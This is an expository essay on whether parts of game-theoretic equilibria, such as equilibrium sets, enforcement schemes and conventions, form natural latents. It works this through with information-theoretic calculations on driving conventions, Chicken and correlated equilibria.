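# Whether game-theoretic equilibrium structure forms a natural latent

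## Natural latents and the parts of an equilibrium

A natural latent is a variable that an observer can read off each of several parts of the world and that accounts for everything those parts have in common. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. It can be measured in any one region, and once it is known, measuring that region doesn't help predict another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proved that, among variables, natural latents are the ones guaranteed to translate between minds that make the same predictions. In game theory, an equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Much cooperation among people, firms and states has this form. It is an open question whether a cooperative equilibrium contains a natural latent and, if so, in which of its parts.

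Two drivers who meet on a road pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and crash otherwise. A passenger who slept through the border crossing wakes up, sees one car keeping left, and can predict that the other will too. At that point the passenger might be said to know several things: the situation has two safe solutions, anyone who drifts over the line will crash, and people here drive on the left. Each is part of the equilibrium's structure, but they differ in how well a single car reveals them and how well they explain the match between the two cars.

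The answer bears on how much very different minds would have in common. Wentworth and Lorell have in mind humans from different cultures, and humans and AI systems. If some part of cooperation is a natural latent, any mind that predicts the same behavior and fully explains it must have an equivalent of that part, whatever else it believes or wants. But a mind can understand a rule without being motivated to follow it, so a shared concept of enforcement might still constrain conduct very little. Instrumental convergence is limited in a similar way. It is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as resources and self-preservation, and it places almost no constraint on the final goals themselves.

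No published work appears to test equilibria against both conditions for a natural latent. The game calculations in this and later sections therefore apply published definitions to published games, but nobody has reviewed the calculations themselves.

### The two conditions

This section relies mainly on two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable, H(X), is the average uncertainty about its value, measured in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin with two heads has 0. The mutual information of two variables, I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when they are independent. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about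 Y for someone who already knows Z.

The observables are the separate parts of the world, X₁ and X₂ in the simplest case. A latent, L, is a variable that a model uses to explain them.

Mediation is the condition that the observables are independent of one another given the latent:

P(x₁, x₂ | L) = P(x₁ | L) · P(x₂ | L)

For example, when a die's bias is unknown, its rolls carry information about each other, because a run of sixes is a reason to expect more sixes. They carry none once the bias is known exactly. The mediation error, I(X₁; X₂ | L), is the information that the observables still share given the latent, and it is zero when the condition holds exactly.

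Redundancy is the condition that each observable alone is enough to determine the latent. There must be one function that computes L from X₁ and another that computes the same L from X₂:

L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a photograph of a bicycle, where any small patch of the frame shows the bicycle's color. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent L that remains after seeing one observable, H(L | X₁) or H(L | X₂), and L is approximately redundant only if both are small.

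A latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy, exactly or to within a small error, is a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent over regions that are not too close together. Measuring any one region carefully gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the chaotic motion of the molecules removes any other connection between distant regions.

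The biased die is a harder case because a single roll is far from enough to determine the bias, although the bias mediates perfectly between the rolls. Any 999 of 1,000 rolls do give about the same estimate as all 1,000. Early work on natural latents relied on this weaker kind of redundancy, in which all the observables but one suffice. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a later post in the same line of research, switched to the strong form because the weak one gives poor numerical bounds. Its example of the strong form is a bucket of water, whose temperature a thermometer can measure at any spot. The die can also meet the strong condition if each observable contains more rolls. Wentworth and Lorell group the rolls into two batches of 500. Each batch gives a fair estimate of the bias, the two estimates nearly agree, and the batches are independent given the bias.

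So whether the same variable over the same rolls passes or fails depends on how an observer divides the data. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* made this point using the example of a dog. No single atom contains the information that it belongs to a dog, since an atom in that state could equally be part of a cat or an elephant, but large pieces of the animal do. Strategies in games present the same difficulty, because one move is often compatible with many plans, while a long record of moves is compatible with far fewer.

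### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if L mediates between the observables, then L determines any variable R that each observable determines on its own.

The proof is short. Since R is redundant, R = f₁(X₁) and also R = f₂(X₂). Given L, the observables X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything computed from X₁ alone is independent of anything computed from X₂ alone. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are the same variable, R. Given L, then, R is independent of itself. For any value r this means

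P(R = r | L) = P(R = r and R = r | L) = P(R = r | L)²

and the only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1. Once L is fixed, every value of R is either certain or impossible, so L fixes R.

Intuitively, the mediator L is a pipe that carries all the information X₁ and X₂ share. Anything an observer can learn from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone must therefore be in L.

With approximate conditions the errors simply add up. The uncertainty about R given L is at most the mediation error of L plus the two redundancy errors of R:

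H(R | L) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | L) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell work this through for a coin. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, with all biases equally likely beforehand, and notes the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often). She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always agree unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The bias mediates exactly, since the two batches are independent given the bias. The general bound, which allows the same redundancy error for each batch, is that the uncertainty about the median given the bias is at most about 0.12 bits. This bound falls to 0.058 bits when we account for the first batch determining its own median with no error.

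Every mediator determines every redundant variable, so a natural latent, which is both, is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Information theorists had studied both extremes much earlier, as measures of common information. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they are the same variable under different names. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, which derives these properties for a biased die rolled in two batches of 1,000, concludes that such a variable is an obvious choice when two parties need a shared word.

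### What the theorem on translation guarantees

Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, though the models may have very different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models assign the same probabilities to the observables and that the latent in each model mediates, meaning that it fully explains the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

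By the previous theorem, a mediator determines every redundant variable. Naturality is therefore sufficient, because Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator.

Redundancy is also necessary because Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent. Given X₁, there is no uncertainty left about X₁, so it is independent of X₂ and the mediation condition holds. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, it would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally choose X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, and these two requirements together are redundancy. We still have to assume that Alice's latent satisfies mediation, because otherwise a constant latent, which explains nothing, would pass the test by being a function of any latent Bob might choose.

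The guarantee has limits that matter for games. It ensures only that Alice's latent can in principle be expressed in terms of Bob's. Alice and Bob still have to work out which of their words refer to which variables, and Bob's latent may contain much more than Alice's. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it is much more sensitive to disagreement about the observables. Two observers can have quite different natural latents even if their predictions differ only in a tiny probability given to some other possibility.

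### The exact case and the constant latent

When both conditions hold with no error, redundancy means that the observables satisfy a deterministic constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and mediation means that they are independent given the shared value. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if some deterministic constraint between the observables makes them independent given its value.

We can arrange the joint probabilities in a table, with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂. If there is an exact natural latent, we can reorder the rows and columns so that all the probability is in separate rectangular blocks along the diagonal, and within each block the row gives no information about the column. The latent is the label of the block. For two drivers who never make mistakes, there are two blocks of one cell each, one where both drive on the left and one where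 both drive on the right, and the label is the side of the road.

Real observables contain much information that they don't share, but they can still have a natural latent. A commenter on Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) gave the example of two strings of 2k random bits whose first k bits are identical and whose other bits are unrelated. The shared first half is an exact natural latent. Similarly, the drivers keep to the same side of the road, but each has their own speed, destination and taste in music.

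A constant latent, which has only one possible value, is always perfectly redundant because its value is already known. Harwood and Gillen point out that its mediation error is I(X₁; X₂), the information the observables share. It therefore mediates only if the observables are independent. At the opposite extreme, a copy of X₁ mediates perfectly and has no redundancy error with respect to X₁, but its redundancy error with respect to X₂ is H(X₁ | X₂).

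Constants and copies are trivial to construct, so they are a useful baseline for any candidate. For example, two flips of a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 agree two times out of three and share only 0.08 bits of information. A constant therefore has a total error of only 0.08 bits, even though it captures none of the shared information. A small error is impressive only when the observables share much more information than the error.

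The drivers do better on this test, even if they are careless. Suppose that the passenger thinks left and right equally likely beforehand, and that each driver independently takes the wrong side 1% of the time. No latent is exactly natural any longer. Every combination of sides has some probability, so f₁ and f₂ would have to agree on all of them, and functions that agree on all combinations never vary. Only a constant is exactly redundant, then, and a constant does not mediate here, because the two drivers' choices are still closely related. Approximately, though, the local rule of the road does very well:

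- Its mediation error is zero, since the drivers' mistakes are independent.
- Its redundancy error is 0.08 bits for each driver, the uncertainty about the rule that remains after seeing one car.
- The constant, by comparison, leaves 0.86 bits unexplained.

Watching a dozen cars instead of one on each side of the comparison would bring the redundancy error close to zero, for the same reason that batches of rolls helped with the die.

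All of this uses the strict, deterministic form of redundancy, in which each observable determines the latent. In the looser, stochastic form, each observable only has to carry as much information about the latent as both do together, so the latent may contain noise that neither reveals. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one of comparable quality. They withdrew it after Harwood and Gillen found an invalid step. Lorell's *Redux* (2026) establishes the result with a new proof, verified by the proof checker Lean, in which the total deterministic error is at most 1,771 times the total stochastic error. Contributors have since reduced the factor to 96 and proved a version for any number of observables.

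A factor of 96 is still large here. Two drivers choosing between two sides share at most 1 bit, so the constant latent already achieves a total error of 1 bit or less. The new theorem improves on that only if the stochastic errors add up to about a hundredth of a bit or less. Measuring H(latent | observable) directly is safer wherever a game allows it.

### Games, equilibria and three candidates

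A game consists of a set of players, each player's available strategies, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Equilibrium here means Nash equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines in the usual way as a combination of strategies in which no player could improve their payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The driving game has three equilibria: both drivers keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a fair coin to choose a side. The third is an equilibrium because neither side is better against a driver who chooses by coin toss. The drivers' choices are independent in that equilibrium, so a constant is enough to explain them.

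Games usually have several equilibria, and the definition does not select one. In the encyclopedia's example, both players get 10 if they both choose one option, 1 if they both choose the other, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing the worse option is still an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would go from 1 to 0.

Many cooperative arrangements are equilibria only when the players expect to meet again. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game, called the stage game, round after round. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* describes two firms bidding against each other, with a probability δ that another round follows each one. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is ten when δ is 0.9. The firms earn 3 each if both bid high and 1 each if both bid low. If only one bids low, it earns 5 and its rival earns 0. In a single round, bidding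 low is better whatever the rival does. Over many rounds, a firm's strategy can depend on earlier bids, and it may keep bidding high because a low bid today would lead its rival to bid low tomorrow. The folk theorem is a family of results showing that, when players are patient enough, threats like this can sustain a very wide range of outcomes.

A threat can be part of an equilibrium even if nobody carries it out. Game theorists distinguish on-path play, what happens when everyone follows the equilibrium, from off-path play, what would happen after a deviation. The definition of a Nash equilibrium places few restrictions on off-path play. In one game that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyzes, a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium even though one player plans, at a late stage, to take a payoff of 4 when 5 is available. Play never reaches that stage, so the bad plan doesn't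 reduce the player's payoff. A stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, rules this out by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium at every point from which play could continue.

An equilibrium in this broad sense has at least three parts that might be natural latents.

- The equilibrium set is all the equilibria that a given game allows. For the drivers it consists of both left, both right and the coin toss. It follows from the strategies and payoffs alone, with no reference to history.
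- The enforcement scheme is the rule that says which deviations are punished, by whom and how. The firms depend on one. The drivers hardly need one, since a driver who switches sides alone suffers for it without anybody having to impose a penalty.
- The convention is the particular equilibrium that a population plays when others were possible, such as keeping left.

The definitions suggest a possible problem with each part. To an observer who knows what game the drivers are playing, the equilibrium set is a constant, so it is perfectly redundant but explains none of the match between the drivers. The enforcement scheme has the opposite problem, since it is hard to observe. An observer might think it equally likely that the firms would answer a low bid with one round of low bids or with low bids forever. If both schemes keep bids high in every round, a thousand rounds of high bids leave that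 observer with the same 1 bit of uncertainty as before. Conventions look the most promising within a single country, but they are also the part that could easily have been different if history had gone another way, which makes it less likely that the same ones hold everywhere.

### Three choices of observables, and the prior

We can't tell from this whether equilibrium structure forms a natural latent until we specify the observables. Three choices are reasonable for games, and each corresponds to a different question.

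The observables may be the players' actions in one play of the game. X₁ is then what one driver does, and X₂ is what the other does at the same meeting. A natural latent is something that can be inferred from either driver's action alone and that accounts for their coordination.

The parts may also be separate interactions in one population, such as two cars meeting on Monday and two different cars meeting a month later. The rule of the road stays the same while the drivers, weather and traffic change. Wentworth and Lorell describe the same pattern for a random process with two timescales. If one component of the state almost certainly persists over a long interval while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled, the persistent component should be an approximate natural latent between the start and end of the interval. A convention seems to fit that description well for as long as it lasts.

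Or the observables may be whole populations, with everything that happens on one country's roads as X₁ and everything on another's as X₂. This is the choice that matters for minds or civilizations that have never met, and it can reverse the result. If two islands settled their driving sides independently, with left and right equally likely on each, then traffic on one gives no information about traffic on the other. They share nothing on this score, and a constant accounts for it. The first island's convention is still perfectly visible in its own traffic, but someone who sees only the second island's traffic remains 1 bit short of knowing it, so it fails redundancy by the largest possible margin for a choice between two sides. (A related theory of concepts, condensation, is more accommodating here, since it allows a latent to belong to some of the observables and not to others.)

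The verdict also depends on the prior, the probabilities an observer assigns before seeing anything. Learning the temperature of a gas is informative only to someone who was unsure of it. Similarly, a passenger who thinks left and right equally likely has 1 bit to learn from the first car, one who is 90% sure of the answer has 0.47 bits to learn, and a local resident has none. The resident already knows what both drivers will do, so for the resident their choices have no mutual information and the convention is a constant. The passenger and the resident also assign different probabilities to the observables, so the theorem on translation does not apply to them. To say that a convention is a natural latent, one has to specify the observables and what the observer is uncertain about.

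## Traffic lights and the game of Chicken

In a Nash equilibrium, each player picks an action independently of the others. An observer who knows which Nash equilibrium is in force therefore learns nothing about one player's action from another's in the same play, and a constant latent is enough to explain both. The actions in a single play share information only if something links them, as a traffic light links the drivers at a crossing. Game theorists study such links as correlated equilibria. The game of Chicken has several, and only some of them contain a natural latent.

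### Advice that nobody gains by ignoring

*Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2014) describes Chicken as two people riding their bikes towards each other, each of whom can veer off at the last moment or stay on course. The same payoffs suit two drivers who reach a crossing at the same time, so this section calls the actions "yield" and "go". The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

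| | Second player yields | Second player goes |
|---|---|---|
| First player yields | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| First player goes | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player would rather go if the other yields (5 instead of 4) and rather yield if the other goes (1 instead of 0).

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of actions, one for each player. Suppose a device draws a pair from the distribution and privately advises each player to take their action in that pair. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can raise their expected payoff by departing from the advice while the other follows it. Nash equilibria are the special case in which the two pieces of advice are independent.

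The test is simple for Chicken when the distribution treats the players alike. Let p be the probability that both yield, r that both go, and q the probability of each outcome in which only one player yields. A player advised to yield loses nothing by obeying if q ≥ p, and a player advised to go loses nothing by obeying if q ≥ r.

Many authors call the device a mediator. For example, Deckelbaum (2018), in *Quantum Correlated Equilibria in Classical Complete Information Games*, writes of a "trusted mediator" that cryptographers have tried to replace with rounds of messages between the players. This sense of the word has little to do with the mediation condition for latents. Given a complete record of the advice, the players' actions are independent, but only because the record determines both. A latent can also satisfy the mediation condition when there is no device.

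Three correlated equilibria of Chicken are worth comparing:

- Public light. A light that both players can see picks one of them to yield, each with probability 1/2. The expected payoff is 3 each.
- Private advice. The device chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes that avoid a crash, and each player learns only their own part. Here p = q = 1/3 and r = 0, and each player expects 3.33.
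- Coin tosses. Each player independently yields with probability 1/2. This is the symmetric mixed Nash equilibrium. The players crash a quarter of the time and expect 2.5 each.

The observables are the two players' actions, X₁ and X₂, in one play. The observer knows which of these arrangements is in use but has not seen the light, the advice or the coins.

Under the coin tosses the actions are independent, so the constant latent is exactly natural and the observer has nothing to find.

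The public light is equally clear. If the first player yields, the light picked the first player, and if the first player goes, it picked the second. The second player's action reveals the same thing by the opposite rule. Once the observer knows whom the light picked, both actions are certain, so they can't carry any further information about each other. "Who yields" is therefore an exact natural latent with 1 bit of entropy, and it accounts for the whole 1 bit that the actions share. (The same probabilities would describe an observer who knows that one particular player always yields but has no idea which, so dependence between players can also be a sign of uncertainty about which of several equilibria is in force.)

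### Two meanings of "what they have in common"

Private advice is a harder case, because a variable can meet one of the two requirements on a natural latent without meeting the other. Information theorists have had a separate measure for each requirement since the 1970s. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) illustrates each measure with an example.

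In one example, two camera systems from different manufacturers watch an intersection and label the vehicles. One system labels an object "car" where the other distinguishes "sedan" from "SUV". Either system's output alone is enough to work out a label such as "light vehicle". The Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the most detailed variable that is an exact function of X₁ and also of X₂. This variable is the largest that satisfies redundancy with no error.

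The other example is a pair of microphones that record one speaker, each with its own background noise. Neither recording determines the voice exactly, but given the voice, the recordings are independent. Wyner's common information is the least information that a latent can carry about the pair while making X₁ and X₂ independent:

C(X₁; X₂) = min I(L; X₁, X₂), over all L with I(X₁; X₂ | L) = 0

Wyner's quantity therefore measures the simplest latent that satisfies mediation with no error. It also applies to a sender who must transmit long records of X₁ to one receiver and X₂ to another without wasting any bits overall. In that case, it is the smallest rate at which the sender can use a line that both receivers share.

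The mutual information is at least the Gács–Körner quantity and at most Wyner's. All three are equal exactly when there is an exact natural latent, meaning a variable that each side can compute and that explains all the dependence between them.

For private advice the three numbers are far apart.

Any variable that can be computed from each player's action alone must be a constant. Suppose that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always agree. The players sometimes yield together, so f₁(yield) = f₂(yield). The first player sometimes yields while the second goes, so f₁(yield) = f₂(go). The first sometimes goes while the second yields, so f₁(go) = f₂(yield). All four values are therefore equal, and the Gács–Körner common information is 0 bits. This argument depends only on which pairs of actions are possible. More generally, *Common Reconstructions in the Successive Refinement Problem with Receiver Side Information*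 (2016) notes that the probabilities matter only through the graph of possible pairs and the total probability of each connected piece. If the device advised both players to yield only one time in fifty, the common information would still be 0, although the actions would have 0.88 bits of mutual information.

Each player goes with probability 1/3, so each action has an entropy of 0.918 bits. The pair of actions has three equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The mutual information between the actions is therefore 0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585 = 0.252 bits.

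Wyner's quantity is harder to compute. *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) points out that explicit formulas exist for only a few special cases, but here we can find the minimum by hand. Let L be any exact mediator. Given a value of L, the probability that both players go is the product of their separate probabilities of going. This product must be zero because the device never causes a crash. So for every value of L, at least one player is certain to yield.

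We can sort the values of L into two groups according to which player is certain to yield (if both are, the value can go in either group). Merging the values within a group keeps the actions independent, since one of them is fixed, and it can't increase the information that L carries. The simplest mediator therefore only has to indicate a player who is certain to yield. The players' roles are interchangeable and entropy is concave, so it is best to indicate each player with probability 1/2. The other player must then go with probability 2/3, so that each of the two outcomes in which only one player goes has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

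Given this latent, 0.918 bits of uncertainty remain about the pair of actions, compared with 1.585 bits without it. The latent therefore carries exactly two thirds of a bit (about 0.667) about the actions, and it takes that much to fully explain the 0.252 bits they share.

| | Public light | Private advice | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff for each player | 3 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| Extractable from both actions (Gács–Körner) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
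| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0.252 bits | 0 bits |
| Simplest exact mediator (Wyner) | 1 bit | 0.667 bits | 0 bits |

Which latent is simplest depends on the measure. Karakasis and Saad also describe common entropy, the smallest entropy H(L) that an exact mediator can have. The latent that names a yielding player is a fair coin, so its entropy is 1 bit, although it shares only 0.667 bits with the actions. A copy of one player's action is simpler by this measure, with an entropy of 0.918 bits. Copies are among the trivial latents from the previous section, so this result is a poor sign for private advice.

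### The sum rule for the two errors

The gap between 0.252 and 0.667 bits sets a lower bound on the redundancy error of any exact mediator. To show this, we need a weaker measure of redundancy than H(latent | observable). Let I(L; X₂ | X₁) be the information that the second player's action gives about the latent L once the first player's action is known, and define I(L; X₁ | X₂) in the same way. These are the errors for stochastic redundancy, which ignores any noise in L that can't be inferred from the two actions together.

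For any latent and any pair of observables, the two errors add up to

I(L; X₂ | X₁) + I(L; X₁ | X₂) = I(L; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | L)

The proof uses the chain rule, which says that the information a pair gives about something is what one member gives plus what the other then adds. Applied to what the two actions reveal about L, it gives

I(L; X₁ | X₂) = I(L; X₁, X₂) − I(L; X₂)

Applied to what L and X₁ together reveal about X₂, taken in both orders, it gives

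I(X₁; X₂) + I(L; X₂ | X₁) = I(L; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | L)

Solving the second equation for I(L; X₂ | X₁) and adding the first makes I(L; X₂) cancel, which leaves the sum rule.

The last term is the mediation error. For an exact mediator it is zero, so the total redundancy error is the information the latent carries minus the information the actions share. Under private advice this is at least 0.667 − 0.252 = 0.415 bits, because an exact mediator must carry at least 0.667 bits. The constant latent's only error is the 0.252 bits of dependence between the actions that it leaves unexplained, so its total error is smaller than that of any exact mediator.

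The strict measure gives larger errors, for example with the latent that names a yielding player. If the first player goes, the latent must name the second. If the first player yields, which happens two thirds of the time, the latent names the first with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4, leaving 0.811 bits of uncertainty. The redundancy error H(L | X₁) is therefore two thirds of 0.811, or 0.541 bits, and H(L | X₂) is the same by symmetry. The two strict errors add up to 1.082 bits instead of 0.415 because, when both players yield, even the complete outcome doesn't reveal which of them the latent names.

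Private advice also fails if we start from redundancy and tolerate some disagreement. Karakasis and Saad describe a relaxed version of the Gács–Körner problem, due to Salamatian and colleagues, that accepts any function of X₁ whose uncertainty given X₂ is at most a set amount. With only two actions, every non-constant function of X₁ is just X₁ relabeled. Its uncertainty given X₂ is 0.667 bits, more than twice the mutual information between the actions.

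### What the players commonly know

The variable that both players can extract also appears in the theory of knowledge. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, defined an event as common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. Although this definition has infinitely many conditions, Aumann also gave a finite test for it.

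A player's information partition groups together the possible states of the world that the player can't tell apart. One state is reachable from another if a chain of states connects them, with each step staying inside a group of one player or the other. The sets of mutually reachable states form a coarser partition called the meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains that an event is common knowledge in a given state exactly when it includes every state reachable from there. This is because, as Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2007) show in *Proof of Proposition 2.17*, if a chain leads to a state where the event is false, then one player can't rule out that the other thinks that the first thinks, and so on, that somebody doesn't know the event.

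After the players receive private advice and before they act, there are three possible states: both yield, only the first yields, and only the second yields. Suppose only the first player is told to yield. Both players then know that the first will yield, since the second can infer it from being told to go. But this isn't common knowledge, because as far as the first player knows, the second may also have been told to yield, and would then be unsure what the first will do.

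The first player can't distinguish "only the first yields" from "both yield", and the second can't distinguish "both yield" from "only the second yields". Together, these overlaps connect all three states, so the meet has a single cell, and the players have common knowledge only of what was certain in advance, such as that they won't crash. Under the public light there are two states and each player can tell them apart, so the meet has two cells and who yields is common knowledge.

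These are the same steps that forced f₁ and f₂ to be constant under private advice and let them vary under the light. A variable that both players can compute must stay constant along every chain, and the most detailed such variable is the label of the cell in the meet. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (Banerjee and Griffith, 2015) traces this construction to at least four independent sources, including Claude Shannon, Gács and Körner, and Aumann. The Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the label.

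So an exact natural latent over the players' actions must be common knowledge between players who know only their own action, and must account for all the dependence between the actions. Both conditions are exact, so even one rare state can join two cells of the meet. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) defines approximate common knowledge for random variables, which may be a closer counterpart to approximate natural latents.

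### Players drawn from a crowd

In one large class of correlated equilibria, mediation holds by definition. Stein and colleagues call a correlated equilibrium of a symmetric game exchangeable if the players' actions are independent and identically distributed given some hidden variable. They have in mind players who are copies of one decision-maker. Such players may, for instance, base their actions on tomorrow's weather, but each has to measure the atmosphere separately, and all interpret their measurements in the same way.

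Exchangeable equilibria also arise when the players come from a large pool of people who can't tell each other apart. Stein and colleagues imagine a conference of game theorists who are all named Alice. Two of them play a game in which they do well only by choosing different actions. They can't imitate the public light by having one always choose the first action and the other always choose the second. If any two attendees would choose differently, a third, if asked, would have to differ from both, which is impossible with only two actions. This argument doesn't apply to the public light because it shows different colors to different roads, which lets the drivers tell their roles apart.

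De Finetti's theorem shows that the distribution of an infinite sequence of random variables doesn't depend on their order if and only if the variables are independent and identically distributed given some hidden variable. That hidden variable is therefore an exact mediator between the actions of any two players from an unlimited pool of interchangeable players.

In Chicken, the matrix of probabilities for an exchangeable equilibrium must satisfy pr ≥ q², and the equilibrium conditions require q to be at least as large as p and r. So p, q and r must all equal 1/4, and the coin tosses are the only exchangeable equilibrium. For two drivers choosing a side of the road, the equilibrium conditions instead require q to be no larger than p or r, so every symmetric correlated equilibrium is exchangeable. That includes a lottery between both drivers choosing left and both choosing right, which has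 an exact natural latent, as we have seen.

Renaming one player's actions turns the public light into this lottery, so the two have the same structure. A natural latent remains a natural latent after the renaming because f₁ and f₂ may be different functions. The renaming does not preserve exchangeability, which requires both players to respond to the hidden variable in the same way.

It also doesn't determine whether anyone can read the hidden variable from an action. Stein and colleagues give an example in which each player chooses A, B or C and both receive the same payoff: 0 if one chooses A and the other C, 1 if both choose B, and 2 otherwise. The state of the world is A or C with equal probability. Each player measures it independently, and the measurement succeeds half the time. A player plays the state if the measurement succeeds and B if it is inconclusive. This is a correlated equilibrium,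 and the state mediates exactly. But each player chooses B half the time, and that choice reveals nothing about the state. The redundancy error is 0.5 bits for each player, while the actions share only 0.25 bits.

### Why some equilibria need a secret

The equilibrium in that example depends partly on the players' ignorance. A player who knew that the state was A would expect the other to choose A or B with equal probability. Choosing A would then give an expected payoff of 2 and choosing B only 1.5, so nobody who knew the state would choose B. Private advice in Chicken depends on ignorance in the same way. A player advised to yield obeys because the other may go. If that player learned that the other had also been advised to yield, going would give a payoff of 5, compared with 4 for yielding.

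Stein and colleagues state a general rule that if both players know the state behind a correlated equilibrium, their play given that state is a Nash equilibrium. An exact natural latent is such a state, since each player can compute it from their own advice and the players' actions are independent given it. A correlated equilibrium can therefore have an exact natural latent only if it is a lottery over Nash equilibria (or a single one, in which case the latent is constant). Private advice can't be such a lottery, because it gives the two players 6.67 in total and no Nash equilibrium of Chicken gives them more than 6. The extra payoff comes from the outcome in which both yield, which is stable only while the advice stays private.

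A lottery over Nash equilibria doesn't always have an exact natural latent. Suppose the public light fails a third of the time, and both players toss coins when it does. They play a Nash equilibrium in every state of the light, and the state still mediates exactly. But a player who yields may be following the light or a coin toss, so each player's action alone leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the state. An exact natural latent also requires that neither player use the same action in two of the lottery's equilibria. If this holds, the label of the equilibrium drawn is the natural latent.

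So an equilibrium may or may not have a natural latent, even within one game with fixed payoffs. All three arrangements in Chicken share the same equilibrium set and none relies on punishment, so neither the equilibrium set nor punishment can explain why only some of them have a natural latent. When a latent that varies passes both tests exactly, it identifies which equilibrium the players are in, so it is much closer to a convention than to the set of equilibria the game allows.

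## Driving sides and naming games

A traffic light coordinates two drivers who reach the same crossing, but its signal gives no information about two other cars that meet elsewhere a month later. Yet all four drivers may keep to the same side of the road. To test whether a convention explains this, we can take separate interactions within one population as the observables.

### What a convention is and how one forms

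The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). As Young (1996) summarizes it in *The Economics of Convention*, everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and has good reason to conform as long as the others do. Lewis also required these facts to be common knowledge. Young defines a convention as an equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction with more than one equilibrium.

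How much of an interaction an observer must see to identify the convention depends on the game. Skyrms, in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, describes a signaling game that Lewis introduced to explain how words get their meanings. A coin toss picks one of two states. A sender sees the state and shows a red or green signal. A receiver sees only the signal and guesses the state, and both players are rewarded if the guess is right. Red can mean the first state and green the second, or the other way round, and the two conventions are equally good. An observer needs to see both the state and the signal to identify the convention, because both conventions use red half the time and so the signal alone gives no information about which is in force. If the observables are records of the state and signal from two plays on different days, the convention is an exact natural latent. Each record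 determines the convention, and the records are independent given the convention because separate coin tosses picked the states.

Neither convention is better than the other. Young models conventions as the result of accumulated precedents. In his 1993 version, each player looks at a small random sample of recent plays, chooses the best response to it, and occasionally makes a mistake. At first the precedents are mixed. Eventually chance makes one side of the road more common, the samples become more alike, and nearly everyone conforms.

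The same process explains why conventions persist and why they sometimes change. Suppose drivers sample ten precedents and 5% of drivers make mistakes. A driver has no reason to abandon the established side unless at least five of the ten precedents were mistakes, which happens in about 6 samples out of 100,000. The population switches only after an unlucky run of such samples, so a convention can last for a long time and then change quickly. When the two conventions have different payoffs, leaving one may take more mistakes than leaving the other. If mistakes are rare, the population then spends nearly all its time in the convention that is harder to leave.

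Like the passenger who slept through the border crossing, a driver in this model has to infer the convention from a few cars. Drivers could not keep the convention going if small samples didn't reveal it, so conventions need some redundancy to survive.

### What a few careless drivers reveal

As we saw, the side of the road is an exact natural latent over two drivers who never make mistakes, and independent mistakes leave its mediation error at zero. The same holds for any two drivers in the country. (Fog that sends several cars across the line together would break mediation for those cars, though probably not for cars that meet a month apart.)

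Redundancy holds less well. If, as before, each driver takes the wrong side 5% of the time and the observer initially thinks left and right equally likely, seeing one driver leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the convention.

Three drivers all agree 86% of the time, which leaves the observer only about 0.002 bits short. Otherwise, one driver disagrees with the other two and in effect cancels one of them, so the observer has no more evidence than a single car would give and is again 0.286 bits short. The average shortfall is about 0.043 bits. With ten drivers it falls to 0.00009 bits, and most of that comes from the rare occasions when five cars keep left and five keep right.

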